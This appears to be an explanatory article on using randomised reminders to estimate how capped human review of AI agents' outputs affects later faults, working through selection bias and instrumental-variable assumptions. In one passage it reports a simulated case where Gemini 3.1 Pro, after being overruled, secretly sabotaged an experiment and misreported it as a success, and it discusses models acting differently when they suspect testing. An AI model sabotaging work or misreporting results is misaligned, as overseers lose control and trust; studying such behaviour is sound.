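# Encouragement designs for measuring how human review changes AI behaviour when reviews are capped

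## Why can't we just compare reviewed and unreviewed outputs?

In an encouragement design, researchers randomly nudge some people or things towards a treatment, without forcing it on any of them, and use the nudge to estimate the treatment's effect. For example, a clinic might send flu-jab reminders to a random half of its patients and later compare how many in each half fell ill. Here, the treatment is human review of an AI model's work. A person examines one of the model's outputs and, where the set-up allows, sends the model a correction. The aim is to measure how much review changes the model's behaviour when it produces far more outputs than people can review.

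Many rules and safety plans depend on people checking AI systems. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, and lists available time among the factors that determine whether oversight works.

Time for review is short. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied staff at the AI company Anthropic who work with AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks on their own). By August 2026, the agents' interactive working hours outnumbered the employees' hours six to one. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read what their agents wrote. Engineers and researchers would need far longer. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and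 the changing nature of work*, highlights the study's figure of 424 hours to read one week of agent output at 250 words a minute. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week reading would get through about 9% of that output, and checking takes much longer than reading.

There is a cap on how many outputs from a given pool people can review. Hiring more reviewers would raise it, but possibly by less than in proportion to their number. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems wears down the skills that oversight needs.

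### How much do people review?

The published figures vary widely, mainly because studies count different things. Much of the data concerns pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase that a maintainer can accept ("merge") or reject. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that AI agents opened on the code-hosting site GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review. Other AI agents did all of the reviewing on most of the rest, and a human took part in only 5,350, or 16% of the total. Some of that human involvement wasn't checking, since 28% of the human comments were instructions to an agent to run or fix something. But a developer can read a change carefully and leave no trace on GitHub, so a missing record doesn't prove that nobody looked. The data is also getting old, since it dates from 2025 according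 to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026).

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked merged pull requests over time and found a much more encouraging picture. The share of agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, which is about the rate for human-written code. But the tracking site Amplifying put a comparable share at 54.5% for mid-July to mid-August 2026, though from a sample of only 268. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such figures are shaky. For 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests in their data, the only person who looked at the code was the developer who had launched the agent. Whether agent-written code falls above or below the human rate for independent review depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their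 own work.

Across agents in general, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 73% of tool calls (single actions, such as running code) appear to have a human in the loop "in some way". That standard is very loose, and Anthropic's own model classified the calls. New users of the company's coding agent let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%.

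None of these is a good estimate of a typical cap. For measuring the effect of review, it matters more that the people in these studies chose for themselves what to look at and had no reason to choose at random.

### An invented example

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day. The company and its numbers are fictional. Each session is one run of the agent on one task, and it produces one output that a person could review before the agent carries on. The company's reviewers have time for 50 reviews a day, so the pool is the day's 1,000 outputs and the cap is 50, or 5%. Reviewing even 5% can take a lot of time. For one of Anthropic's engineers, 5% of the week's agent output would take about 21 hours to read.

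The outcome is whether the model's next action in that session contains a fault, such as deleting the wrong file. An automatic check grades the next action in all 1,000 sessions in the same way. If only reviewers looked for faults, the reviewed sessions would seem worse simply because somebody had checked them.

Statisticians describe the effect of review with two "potential outcomes" for each session. Y(1) is the outcome if a person reviews the output, and Y(0) is the outcome if nobody does. Each equals 1 if the model's next action contains a fault and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of review on a session is Y(1) − Y(0). If the next action would contain a fault without review but not with it, the effect is 0 − 1 = −1, which means review prevented one fault.

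Each session happens only once, so researchers can observe its outcome with review, Y(1), or without review, Y(0), but never both. They therefore have to rely on averages over groups of sessions, and the difficulty is finding a group whose outcomes can stand in for the missing ones.

The company's reviewers are good at their job, so they go for the sessions that look dangerous. The fault rates come out like this:

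| Sessions | Number | Fault rate with review, Y(1) | Fault rate without review, Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 50 | 30% (visible in the logs) | 50% (nobody can see this) |
| Unreviewed | 950 | unknown | 10% (visible in the logs) |

Of the 50 reviewed sessions, 15 go on to have a fault, and 25 would have without review. Review therefore prevents 10 faults a day, and its average effect on the reviewed sessions is 30% − 50% = −20 percentage points.

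Review lowers the fault rate in reviewed sessions from 50% to 30%, but the logs don't contain the 50%, because it is the rate those sessions would have had without review. An analyst working from the logs sees a 30% fault rate among reviewed sessions and 10% among unreviewed ones, and concludes that review *adds* 20 percentage points of faults when it actually removes 20. A manager who scrapped review on this basis would raise the daily total from 110 faults to 120.

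It helps to split the analyst's number into its two parts:

30% − 10% = (30% − 50%) + (50% − 10%)

+20 points = −20 points + 40 points

The first bracket is the true effect on the reviewed sessions. The second is selection bias, which is the gap that would have existed between the two groups even if nobody had reviewed anything. If D = 1 for a reviewed session, D = 0 for an unreviewed one, and E is an average, the selection bias is E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]. Collecting more logs doesn't shrink this bias, so a year of data from this company would just give the analyst a very precise estimate of plus 20.

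### The bias can also flatter review

Reviewers don't predictably pick the riskiest outputs, so an analyst can't say which way the naive comparison is biased. If they always did, the comparison would make review look worse than it is.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) compared 3,109 agent-written pull requests by who had reviewed them. Maintainers merged 68% of those with only human reviewers, against 45% of those with only AI reviewers. The paper concludes that human involvement substantially improves outcomes. That may be true, but busy maintainers may well choose to review changes they already want. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites earlier work in which features of a pull request's description were associated with both human engagement and merging. A clear description of a useful change could attract a human reviewer and also get the change merged, even if the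 review itself contributed nothing. The 23-point gap could come from human review, from the selection of which changes humans review, or from both, and the merge rates can't show how much each contributed.

Task difficulty could also make review look more effective than it is. In Anthropic's data, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. If complex tasks also produce more faults, which seems likely, the calls with human involvement would tend to have fewer faults even if the humans had no effect.

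People who review AI outputs may also differ from people who don't. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) mathematically models a worker who can hand a task to an AI system and then choose how much effort to put into verifying the result. Some workers are better at checking than others, and in the model a tiny difference in that ability can determine whether a worker verifies the AI's output or doesn't check it at all. This result is theoretical, but if real workers behave similarly, reviewed outputs come disproportionately from people who are good at spotting errors. Those people may also give the agent better instructions.

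### Why not adjust for risk?

The obvious fix is to compare similar sessions. If the company's software gives every output a risk score before anyone reviews it, the analyst can compare reviewed and unreviewed sessions with similar scores, directly or through a regression.

Suppose 250 of the 1,000 sessions get a high score, and the reviewers pick all 50 of their sessions from these. That leaves 200 unreviewed sessions with high scores, which have a fault rate of 25%, and 750 with low scores, which have a fault rate of 6%. Together they have the same 95 faults among 950 unreviewed sessions as before. The analyst drops the low-score sessions and compares fault rates in the rest, which are 30% with review and 25% without. Review now seems to raise the fault rate by 5 percentage points.

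This is closer than plus 20 to the true effect of minus 20, but adjusting has removed only 15 of the 40 points of selection bias, leaving 25. The reviewers picked the 50 sessions that looked worst to them, rather than picking at random among the high scores, and they used information that the score doesn't capture. One reviewer remembers that the agent made a mess of the billing code last week. Another has just heard a colleague complain about the customer involved. Nobody logs this information, so we can't adjust for it.

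Accounts of how developers work make this plausible. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight and relied on personal rules of thumb, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. An engineer quoted in the Anthropic study compared agents to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. If the agents' own signals don't distinguish trivial problems from urgent ones, engineers have to sort them using whatever they happen to know.

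The score may also be a poor measure of risk. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 parliamentary questions into policy topics under eight configurations, and extracted a confidence score for each answer. The configurations were about equally accurate, at 68% to 70%, but a rule of sending any answer that scored below 0.99 to a human would have flagged 0.9% of answers under one configuration and 41% under another. As Yorke points out, the score was not a calibrated probability of being correct. Two outputs with the same score can carry quite different risks, so matching outputs on the score doesn't ensure that they are matched on risk.

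Comparing outputs with the same score would give the right answer if reviewers chose at random among them, and a company that recorded more of its reviewers' reasons could get closer to that answer. But the analyst can't tell from the logs whether the adjustment has worked. In the high-score sessions, the fault rate was 30% with review and 25% without. Without review, the reviewed sessions might have had a fault rate of 50%, in which case review cut it by 20 points. They might have had a rate of 30%, in which case review did nothing. Or they might have had a rate of 25%, in which case the adjustment was perfect and review raised the rate by 5 points. All three possibilities would produce the same logs, so the analyst has to choose between them by making an assumption about how reviewers decide what to review.

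### A random nudge

An encouragement design gets around this by using chance to influence which sessions are reviewed. Each day, the company's software would pick some of the 1,000 sessions at random and show reviewers a reminder to look at them. Reviewers could still ignore a reminder or review a session without one, so nobody would have to skip an output that looked dangerous. Because the reminders are assigned at random, the sessions with and without them should start out equally risky on average, including in ways the company doesn't log. If the two groups' fault rates then differ by more than luck would explain, the reminders caused the difference, and under some further assumptions that difference can be used to estimate the effect of review itself. The cap complicates this, because a review given to one session has to be taken from another. There also seems to be no published experiment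 in which researchers randomly encouraged human review of AI outputs under a fixed cap and measured what the model did next. The case for running one therefore has to draw on the statistics of nudges in other fields and on experiments about how models respond to being observed.

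## In what ways can review change what a model does?

Human review of a finished output can change a model's behaviour only in two ways. The review can affect what the model does afterwards, or the model can act differently beforehand because a review might be coming. A reviewer who finds a bad line of code can keep it from reaching the customer, but can't affect how the model wrote it.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed oversaw agents in four ways: they set controls in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it in real time, and reviewed the results. Reviewing a result can still happen early in the agent's work, because an agent can finish one output with hours of the session left, as in the invented company.

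Review can have four different effects, and it's easy to measure one while claiming to have measured another:

- **Editing:** the reviewer changes or blocks the output.
- **Correction:** the model receives the reviewer's correction and acts differently later in the same session.
- **Anticipation:** the model acts differently before any review, because its prompt or its training indicates that review is likely.
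- **Carry-over:** reviews enter a memory store or training data, and change later sessions or later versions of the model.

| Effect | Unit | Outcome | When to measure it | Could nudging single outputs detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | One output | Faults in what the company delivers | When the reviewer has finished | Yes, but it isn't a change in the model |
| Correction | One session | Faults in the model's later actions | At the next action and at the end of the session | Yes |
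| Anticipation | All the sessions that share an expectation of review | Faults in outputs that nobody has reviewed yet | Before review | No, because the nudge comes after the output |
| Carry-over | One memory store or one version of the model | Faults in later sessions | Days or months later | Not if nudged and un-nudged sessions share the memory or the version |

### Editing the output

People edit and discard a lot of what agents produce. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. Only 59.4% of the agents' code survived into the developers' commits (saved changes to the codebase), and the developers chose not to commit most of the rest. These edits and rejections may not have changed the kind of code the agents wrote afterwards.

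The company can measure this effect without a random nudge because its logs contain the agent's unedited output, the potential outcome that is missing, and hard to estimate, elsewhere. It can grade both that output and the version the reviewer let through, then subtract one grade from the other.

An analyst can mistake blocking for a change in the model. In the invented company, review cut the faults in the reviewed sessions from 25 to 15. Suppose the reviewers sent no corrections and only stopped 10 of the 25 sessions that were heading for a fault, before the agent could do anything else. If the log counts stopped sessions as fault-free, it shows the same drop even though the model hasn't changed. To avoid this, the company can have the agent propose its next action in every session, including those a reviewer wants to stop, and grade the proposal before anything runs.

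### Why corrections are the main target

The correction effect is a change in the model's behaviour that can differ from one session to the next. Suppose the software nudges someone to review session 312 but not session 313. The agent in session 312 may then get a correction that the agent in session 313 doesn't. Until then, both agents had the same expectation of review, memory and model version, so neither anticipation nor carry-over can explain a difference between them. An encouragement design that nudges people to review single outputs is therefore well suited to measuring the correction effect but poorly suited to measuring anticipation or carry-over.

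A review doesn't always produce a correction, though. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents whose work contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at spotting defects varied a lot. All of them would count as having reviewed the work, but a missed defect gives the agent no correction to respond to.

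If a review without a correction leaves the agent alone, the effect of review splits into two parts:

effect of review = share of reviews that lead to a correction × average effect of those corrections

In the invented company, review lowers the fault rate in reviewed sessions by 20 percentage points. If 40% of reviews lead to a correction, the corrections must lower the fault rate by an average of 50 points in the sessions that get them, since 0.4 × −50 = −20. If every review leads to a correction, the average reduction is only 20 points per corrected session. The first case would need better reviewers and the second better corrections, so it's useful to record whether each review led to a correction and what the correction said. The calculation is slightly off if approvals also go into the conversation, because a message like "looks good, carry on" is also an input to the model.

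### Do agents act on corrections?

The best randomised evidence comes from a study at Meta in which the reviewer was software. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an observer that checked a coding agent's work every five steps. If it detected a problem, such as an endless loop or a departure from the user's instructions, it inserted a correction into the agent's conversation. For a random subset of sessions, the team switched the corrections off but left the detection running. The observer found misbehaviour in 18.61% of checks when corrections were off and 15.14% when they were on, a relative fall of about a fifth.

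This is close to the comparison we want, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The significance test gives a p-value of 0.00003 by treating all 8,032 checks as independent, but they come from only 1,470 sessions, and an agent that is stuck at one check is quite likely to be stuck at the next. In the worst case, where all the checks within a session give the same answer, the test statistic falls from about 4.2 to about 1.8, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. Real sessions won't be that uniform, so the effect is probably real. It may also be larger than 3.5 points for later checks, because the first check in each session comes before any correction could have arrived. Another weakness is that the same detector triggered the corrections and graded the results.

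The team also ran a 15-day test with corrections enabled for half of live traffic. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often per session. These changes are small partly because the comparison includes sessions in which the observer had nothing to correct.

*Wink* reports that agents recovered in 90.93% of the sessions with a single correction. This is a much more impressive number, but there was no comparison group, so we don't know how many of those agents would have recovered without a correction.

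Agents probably fix many of their errors without review. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 records of agents doing web and desktop tasks. The agents resolved 725 of them (52%) without outside help. The rate was 33% for a GPT-5 agent doing web tasks and 66% for one of the desktop agents. The difference between 52% and 91% does not measure the effect of correction, because the agents, tasks and definitions of an error all differ. But if about half of faults go away anyway, a fault going away after a correction is clearly weak evidence that the correction worked. Nanda and colleagues also noticed that when a correction arrived late, the agent had sometimes already recovered.

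The Meta team checked a sample of the failures by hand and found that in 37% of them, the agent had ignored the correction it received.

### What about corrections from people?

There is plenty of data on how often people correct agents but very little on what the corrections achieve. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users of Anthropic's coding agent corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Counting interruptions raises the figure to 50.2%. The dataset contains what the agents did next, but not what they would have done if the user had not intervened.

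Counting corrections and comparing outcomes doesn't solve this. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned 109 real coding sessions into repeatable tasks with a simulated user who speaks up only when the agent's progress calls for it. Stronger agents generally finished more of the work and needed fewer corrections. Bad work gets more corrections, which is the invented company's selection problem, but here we know the selection rule because the researchers wrote it.

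*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a set-up closer to human review. Expert freelancers marked AI agents' work on 322 real jobs from the freelancing site Upwork against a list of criteria, with a written comment on each criterion. Giving an agent those comments and letting it try again is a sensible way to study correction. But a second attempt can beat the first through luck or extra time, so the experiment would also need agents that try again without the comments.

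Laboratory studies suggest how much the content of a correction matters. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models had up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, a second model that could see the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the answer. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models ended up 15–25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, they ended up 3–8% below it. The explanations still helped a great deal. With them, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. These models are well over a year old, and current ones may respond better. The difference between the two kinds of feedback is the more useful finding here, because real reviewers write both, and an experiment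 on review would estimate an average over whatever its reviewers wrote.

Feedback can even make things worse. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small language models attempted a tool call, saw it fail, and got an error message. They then wrote out the identical failed call on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the attempt. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in the transcript, and the wording of the error message played a minor part. An error message isn't a human review, and the result gives no reason to expect the same from a frontier agent, but it is a good reason not to assume in the analysis that review can only help.

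### The next action may be too soon

The invented company grades the model's next action, where the correction effect is easiest to isolate because little else has had time to happen. However, agents sometimes fix a fault and later undo the fix. *SecondChance* (2026) tracked this on three benchmarks for tool-using agents. Agents that had corrected an error with the help of a plan later undid the correction in 13 of 84 runs on one benchmark, 4 of 58 on another and 1 of 26 on the third. In a separate test, the researchers' software made the repair and then handed control back to the agent. The agent undid the repair at least once in 20 of 180 runs, and 17 runs ended with it undone.

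These weren't human corrections, and the rates vary too much between benchmarks to use in a calculation. But they suggest that the company should grade the end of the session as well as the next action. The difference between reviewed and unreviewed sessions could shrink by the end, though, even if the correction worked perfectly, because in an unreviewed session the customer may notice the fault and complain, or the agent may fix it without help. Reporting both measures would show whether review prevents faults or mostly gets them fixed sooner.

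### Does a model behave differently if it expects review?

Most experiments on this question vary the information about observation in the model's prompt. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates in which four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued for ten rounds about whether AI is conscious. Only a notice in the prompt varied, with 20 debates for each of five versions.

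The main outcome was lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The researchers measured how much this ratio rose between the first and last rounds, along with the average message length.

| What the notice told the agents | Rise in lexical diversity | Average message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
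| You are under monitoring and evaluation (no observer named) | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI auditor is monitoring you, with no humans watching | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are your audience, but aren't monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

Most of this pattern could be noise. After correcting for the number of comparisons, only the gap in diversity between the top and bottom rows is statistically significant. The difference between monitored and unmonitored agents, which matters most for review, is not significant. The result for message length is much firmer. Agents with a passive audience wrote longer messages than every other group, by about 3%.

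The replication results are also oddly similar. The researchers ran four of the five versions twice, and three of the four pairs of averages match to the first decimal place (20.4% and 20.4%, for instance). With 20 debates per group and this much spread between debates, two independent runs would typically differ by a point or two, so the close match is not very reassuring.

Even if we accept the experiment's result, it covers only one model and one topic, the nature of the model itself. The experiment also measures style, and an agent that uses a wider vocabulary under observation might delete the wrong file just as often.

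In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem identified patterns of activity in open-source reasoning models associated with recognising a test, then pushed the models towards or away from those patterns. This changed the models' safety behaviour significantly, but the effects differed between models. A result from one model may therefore not carry over to another, and a general rule such as "models behave better when watched" may not hold.

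*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) examines serious misconduct in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, an agent at an AI lab has objected to an experiment and been overruled. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs (58%) in which it voiced a suspicion that the scenario was a test, and in 4 of the 8 (50%) in which it didn't. Suspecting a test didn't obviously make it behave better, but 20 runs are too few to interpret this difference, and nobody randomised the suspicion.

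In one of those transcripts, a direct question did change what the agent reported, but it came too late to stop the sabotage. Gemini had replaced a key file with zeros, let the three-hour training run finish, and posted a summary that described the run as a success. It admitted the change only when the simulated project lead asked whether the run had used the approved files.

None of these studies randomises review. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo recorded and analysed the "unmonitored" debates in the same way as the others, so only the notice differed. Announcing review can have an effect even if no reviewer turns up, and a reviewer can also correct an agent that had no warning. To measure the effect of expecting review, a company would have to randomise the announcement between sessions or between whole deployments. Nudging reviewers wouldn't measure this effect unless the model could see the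 nudge.

The two effects overlap a little within a session, because a correction both gives the agent information about the fault and reveals that a person is reading. If the agent is more careful for the next hour, either could be the reason. An encouragement design would measure the combined effect, which is enough to estimate what a review achieves, but it can't separate the two.

Anticipation could also come from training, with no announcement at all. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, borrow a model of deterrence from the economics of crime. Let p be the chance of an audit, Ω the gain to the AI system from a persuasive but wrong answer, and G the difference in reward between passing an audit and failing one. Training then favours the honest answer when

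p × G > Ω

With the invented company's cap of 5% and random audits, G has to be more than 20 times Ω. Deterrence is therefore possible under a low cap, but only if the penalty for failing an audit is large enough to make up for how rarely audits happen. The researchers used a version of this idea to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and cut its coding hallucinations by up to 52%. Their auditor was another model, which they trained alongside the first. Nudging a person to review one more output would leave p practically unchanged, so it wouldn't detect this kind of effect.

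### When corrections outlast the session

By default, a correction may not outlast the session. Zavattari, Prencipe and Tommasi (2026) complain in *Human Interventions as Labels* that when a person steps in to fix an agent's behaviour, the intervention is "discarded or, at best, replayed as training data".

*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) separates the correction effect from carry-over. The researchers challenged chatbots over responses they considered harmful, and every model accepted the criticism within the session, on every prompt. They then put the original prompts to fresh sessions, later the same day and again after seven days. They assumed the corrections couldn't affect these sessions, because nothing connected them to the earlier ones. The 100% success rate within sessions is somewhat suspect, because a model passed by acknowledging the harm and agreeing with the criticism,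 which is much easier than doing the next task properly.

Corrections can carry over to later tasks once an agent has a memory. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) took corrections that real users had given to coding agents and tested whether six models would respect the same kinds of preference in later tasks. With no record of the corrections, the models complied with 31.6% of the preferences. A standard memory system raised that to 42.5%, and putting all of the rules into the prompt raised it to 55.0%. The best result, 70.1%, came from turning the corrections into specific rules and checking the agent's work against them as it worked. Storing corrections therefore helps, but agents often break the relevant rule even when it is in their prompt.

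The effect of a correction also depends on whether it is made in the agent's memory or in conversation. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested agents that save claims from one chat and reuse them in later ones. Two turns spent explicitly editing the memory cut the failure rate in later chats from 35.3% to 29.9% for one agent and from 36.5% to 30.9% for another. Retracting the claim in conversation did less. In follow-up chats in the same subject area, it cut the first agent's failure rate from 36.3% to 33.6%.

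A shared memory would interfere with the invented company's experiment. Suppose a reviewer corrects session 312 in the morning, and the correction goes into a memory used by all the company's agents. The agents in that afternoon's un-nudged sessions then benefit as much as those in the nudged ones. The comparison between the two groups would miss this benefit, however large it was. It could also understate the correction effect, because the un-nudged agents would already have some of the information the reviewers were about to give them. The simplest precaution is to freeze the memory and the model version while the experiment runs. If the company also wants to measure carry-over, it can give each team's agents a separate memory and randomise whole teams.

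## How does a random nudge reveal the effect of review?

We assume for now that the invented company has brought in enough extra reviewers to look at any session they want, so the cap doesn't apply. Whenever an agent finishes its output, the software flips a virtual coin. If it comes up heads, the reviewers see a reminder for that session, but they can ignore it.

For each session, the company logs three variables, each either 0 or 1. Z is 1 if the software encouraged review of the output, D is 1 if the session was reviewed, and Y is 1 if the agent's next action contained a fault.

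Suppose a day's 1,000 sessions come out like this:

| | Encouraged (Z = 1) | Unencouraged (Z = 0) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 500 | 500 | |
| Reviewed | 150 (30%) | 50 (10%) | +20 points |
| Faults | 40 (8%) | 60 (12%) | −4 points |

The difference in review rates, 20 percentage points, is the first stage. The difference in fault rates, minus 4 points, is the effect of encouragement, also called the intention-to-treat effect. Real data would be noisier, but this example treats the numbers as exact. A coin flip assigned the reminders, so they were the only systematic difference between the two groups and caused both gaps.

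Minus 4 points is not the effect of review, because most of the reminders made no difference to whether anyone reviewed the session. For every 100 sessions, the reminders produced 20 extra reviews and 4 fewer faults. If the extra reviews are the only reason for the fall in faults, each one lowered the chance of a fault by

effect of encouragement ÷ first stage = −4 ÷ 20 = −0.20

or 20 percentage points. This is the Wald ratio, and it means that five extra reviews prevented one fault.

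Selection bias comes back if the analyst keeps only the encouraged sessions that were reviewed. Suppose those sessions had a fault rate of 20%, compared with 12% among unencouraged sessions. The rate would be higher because reviewers still chose which reminders to follow. The analyst has to compare all the encouraged sessions, including the 350 that nobody reviewed, with all the unencouraged ones.

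### Four types of session

Dividing one difference by another looks a bit too easy, and it gives the effect of review only under certain assumptions. To find out which, we need to know how each session would respond to a reminder. Let D(1) be a session's review status if the software encourages review, and D(0) its status if the software doesn't. There are four possible combinations:

| Type | D(1) | D(0) | Example |
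|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | 1 | 0 | A slightly odd session that a reviewer opens only because of the reminder |
| Always-reviewed | 1 | 1 | An agent proposes to delete a customer's database, and a reviewer opens the session at once |
| Never-reviewed | 0 | 0 | An agent has reformatted a spreadsheet, and reviewers dismiss the reminder |
| Defier | 0 | 1 | A reviewer would have opened the session, but assumes from the reminder that a colleague is already on it |

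The company sees only one of D(1) and D(0) for each session. When a reviewer opens an encouraged session, the company can't tell from the logs whether that session is a complier or always-reviewed.

The four types also depend on review being defined as yes or no. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide for experimenters, warns that these types are not enough when people can receive part of a treatment. A reviewer who skims the first page of an output has arguably done half a review. The company should therefore decide before the experiment what counts as a review. For example, it could require the reviewer to read the whole output and then either approve it or send a correction.

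### What has to be true?

The Wald ratio estimates the effect of review only if five assumptions hold. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, sets out four of them in detail and takes for granted the fifth, that sessions don't affect each other.

Random assignment is the easiest to arrange, since the company controls the coin. The encouraged and unencouraged sessions then have the same mix of types, on average. An engineer could spoil this by telling the software to send extra reminders for billing sessions, unless the analyst accounted for the change. Random assignment is enough to interpret the minus 4 as a causal effect of encouragement. The rest of the list is needed to get from that effect to the effect of review.

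The first stage can't be zero. If reviewers ignored every reminder, the analyst would be dividing by zero, and if they ignored nearly all of them, a small chance difference in fault rates would produce a huge estimate. The company can check this assumption directly by comparing the 30% and 10% review rates.

The exclusion restriction is much harder to check. It requires the reminder to affect the agent's next action only by changing whether somebody reviews the output. Imbens calls it the most critical assumption and typically the most controversial, and he suggests thinking it through separately for each type. In a never-reviewed session, the reminder must not affect the agent's next action. If a reviewer sees the reminder and doesn't open the output, but limits the agent's permissions as a precaution, the assumption fails. In an always-reviewed session, the reminder must not make the reviewer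 read more carefully.

Monotonicity means there are no defiers. This seems reasonable for a reminder, which gives reviewers an extra reason to open a session and rarely a reason not to. It is much less reasonable if the company uses the random assignment of sessions to reviewers as its nudge to save effort. *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994) gives the example of two officials who screen applicants for a social programme, one of whom admits more people. Monotonicity requires the more generous official to admit everyone the stricter one would, which is unlikely if they weigh several criteria differently. Similarly, a reviewer who opens 30% of sessions may skip some billing sessions that a colleague who opens 10% would open.

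Wrongly assuming that there are no defiers can ruin an estimate. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026) reanalysed 331,971 arrests in Philadelphia, where the courts assigned cases to judges at random. It used assignment to the most lenient judge as the nudge, to estimate how pretrial detention affects sentence length. A standard regression gave an estimate of 666 extra days. But a statistical test rejected the assumptions, and two methods that allow for some defiers gave estimates of 51 and 56 days, neither distinguishable from zero.

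Finally, there must be no interference between sessions. A reminder about session 312 must not change whether anyone reviews session 313, or what the agent does in that session. This is plausible while reviewers have time to spare, but it is the assumption that a cap on reviews threatens.

### Why the ratio works

Let a, n, c and d be the shares of sessions that are always-reviewed, never-reviewed, compliers and defiers. Random assignment makes these shares the same among encouraged and unencouraged sessions. Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without review, as before. If there is no interference and the exclusion restriction holds, a session can have only these two outcomes, whether or not it gets a reminder.

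Among encouraged sessions, the always-reviewed ones and the compliers get a review, while the never-reviewed ones and the defiers don't. Their average outcome is therefore

E[Y | Z = 1] = a × E[Y(1) | always] + n × E[Y(0) | never] + c × E[Y(1) | complier] + d × E[Y(0) | defier]

Without encouragement, the compliers lose their review and the defiers gain one:

E[Y | Z = 0] = a × E[Y(1) | always] + n × E[Y(0) | never] + c × E[Y(0) | complier] + d × E[Y(1) | defier]

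Now subtract the unencouraged average from the encouraged one. The always-reviewed and never-reviewed terms are identical in both, so they cancel, which leaves

effect of encouragement = c × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | complier] − d × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | defier]

The same bookkeeping for review rates gives the first stage:

E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0] = (a + c) − (a + d) = c − d

Monotonicity sets d to zero. The effect of encouragement is then c times the average effect of review among compliers, and the first stage is c. Dividing one by the other leaves

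Wald ratio = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | complier]

This is the local average treatment effect (LATE), the average effect over only the sessions whose review status the reminder would change. The proof doesn't require review to have the same effect on every session, and it doesn't restrict how reviewers choose sessions. They can use information that nobody logs, which is why the risk score failed.

Monotonicity matters so much because the defiers' term is subtracted. Suppose 25% of sessions are compliers, in which review cuts the fault rate by 12 points, and 5% are defiers, in which it cuts the rate by 60 points. The first stage is still 20 points. The compliers contribute 0.25 × −12 = −3 points to the effect of encouragement, and the defiers contribute −0.05 × −60 = +3 points, because the reminders stopped people from reviewing those sessions. The company would measure an effect of zero even though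 review prevents faults in both groups.

This example depends on the defiers benefiting far more from review than the compliers do. If review cut the fault rate by 20 points in both groups, the Wald ratio would be minus 20 with or without defiers. Imbens also points out that a few defiers bias the estimate only slightly when there are many more compliers.

### Counting the types

The company can't tell which sessions are compliers, but it can work out what share are. Only always-reviewed sessions get a review without encouragement, so they make up 10% of all sessions. Only never-reviewed sessions go without a review despite encouragement, so they make up 70%. The remaining 20% are compliers, which matches the first stage.

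Faults can be sorted in a similar way. Imai (2021), in *Noncompliance in Randomized Experiments*, lays out which types can appear in each combination of encouragement and treatment. With the invented company's numbers filled in, and no defiers, the table looks like this:

| | Encouraged | Unencouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | Always-reviewed and compliers: 150 sessions, 30 faults | Always-reviewed only: 50 sessions, 20 faults |
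| Unreviewed | Never-reviewed only: 350 sessions, 10 faults | Never-reviewed and compliers: 450 sessions, 40 faults |

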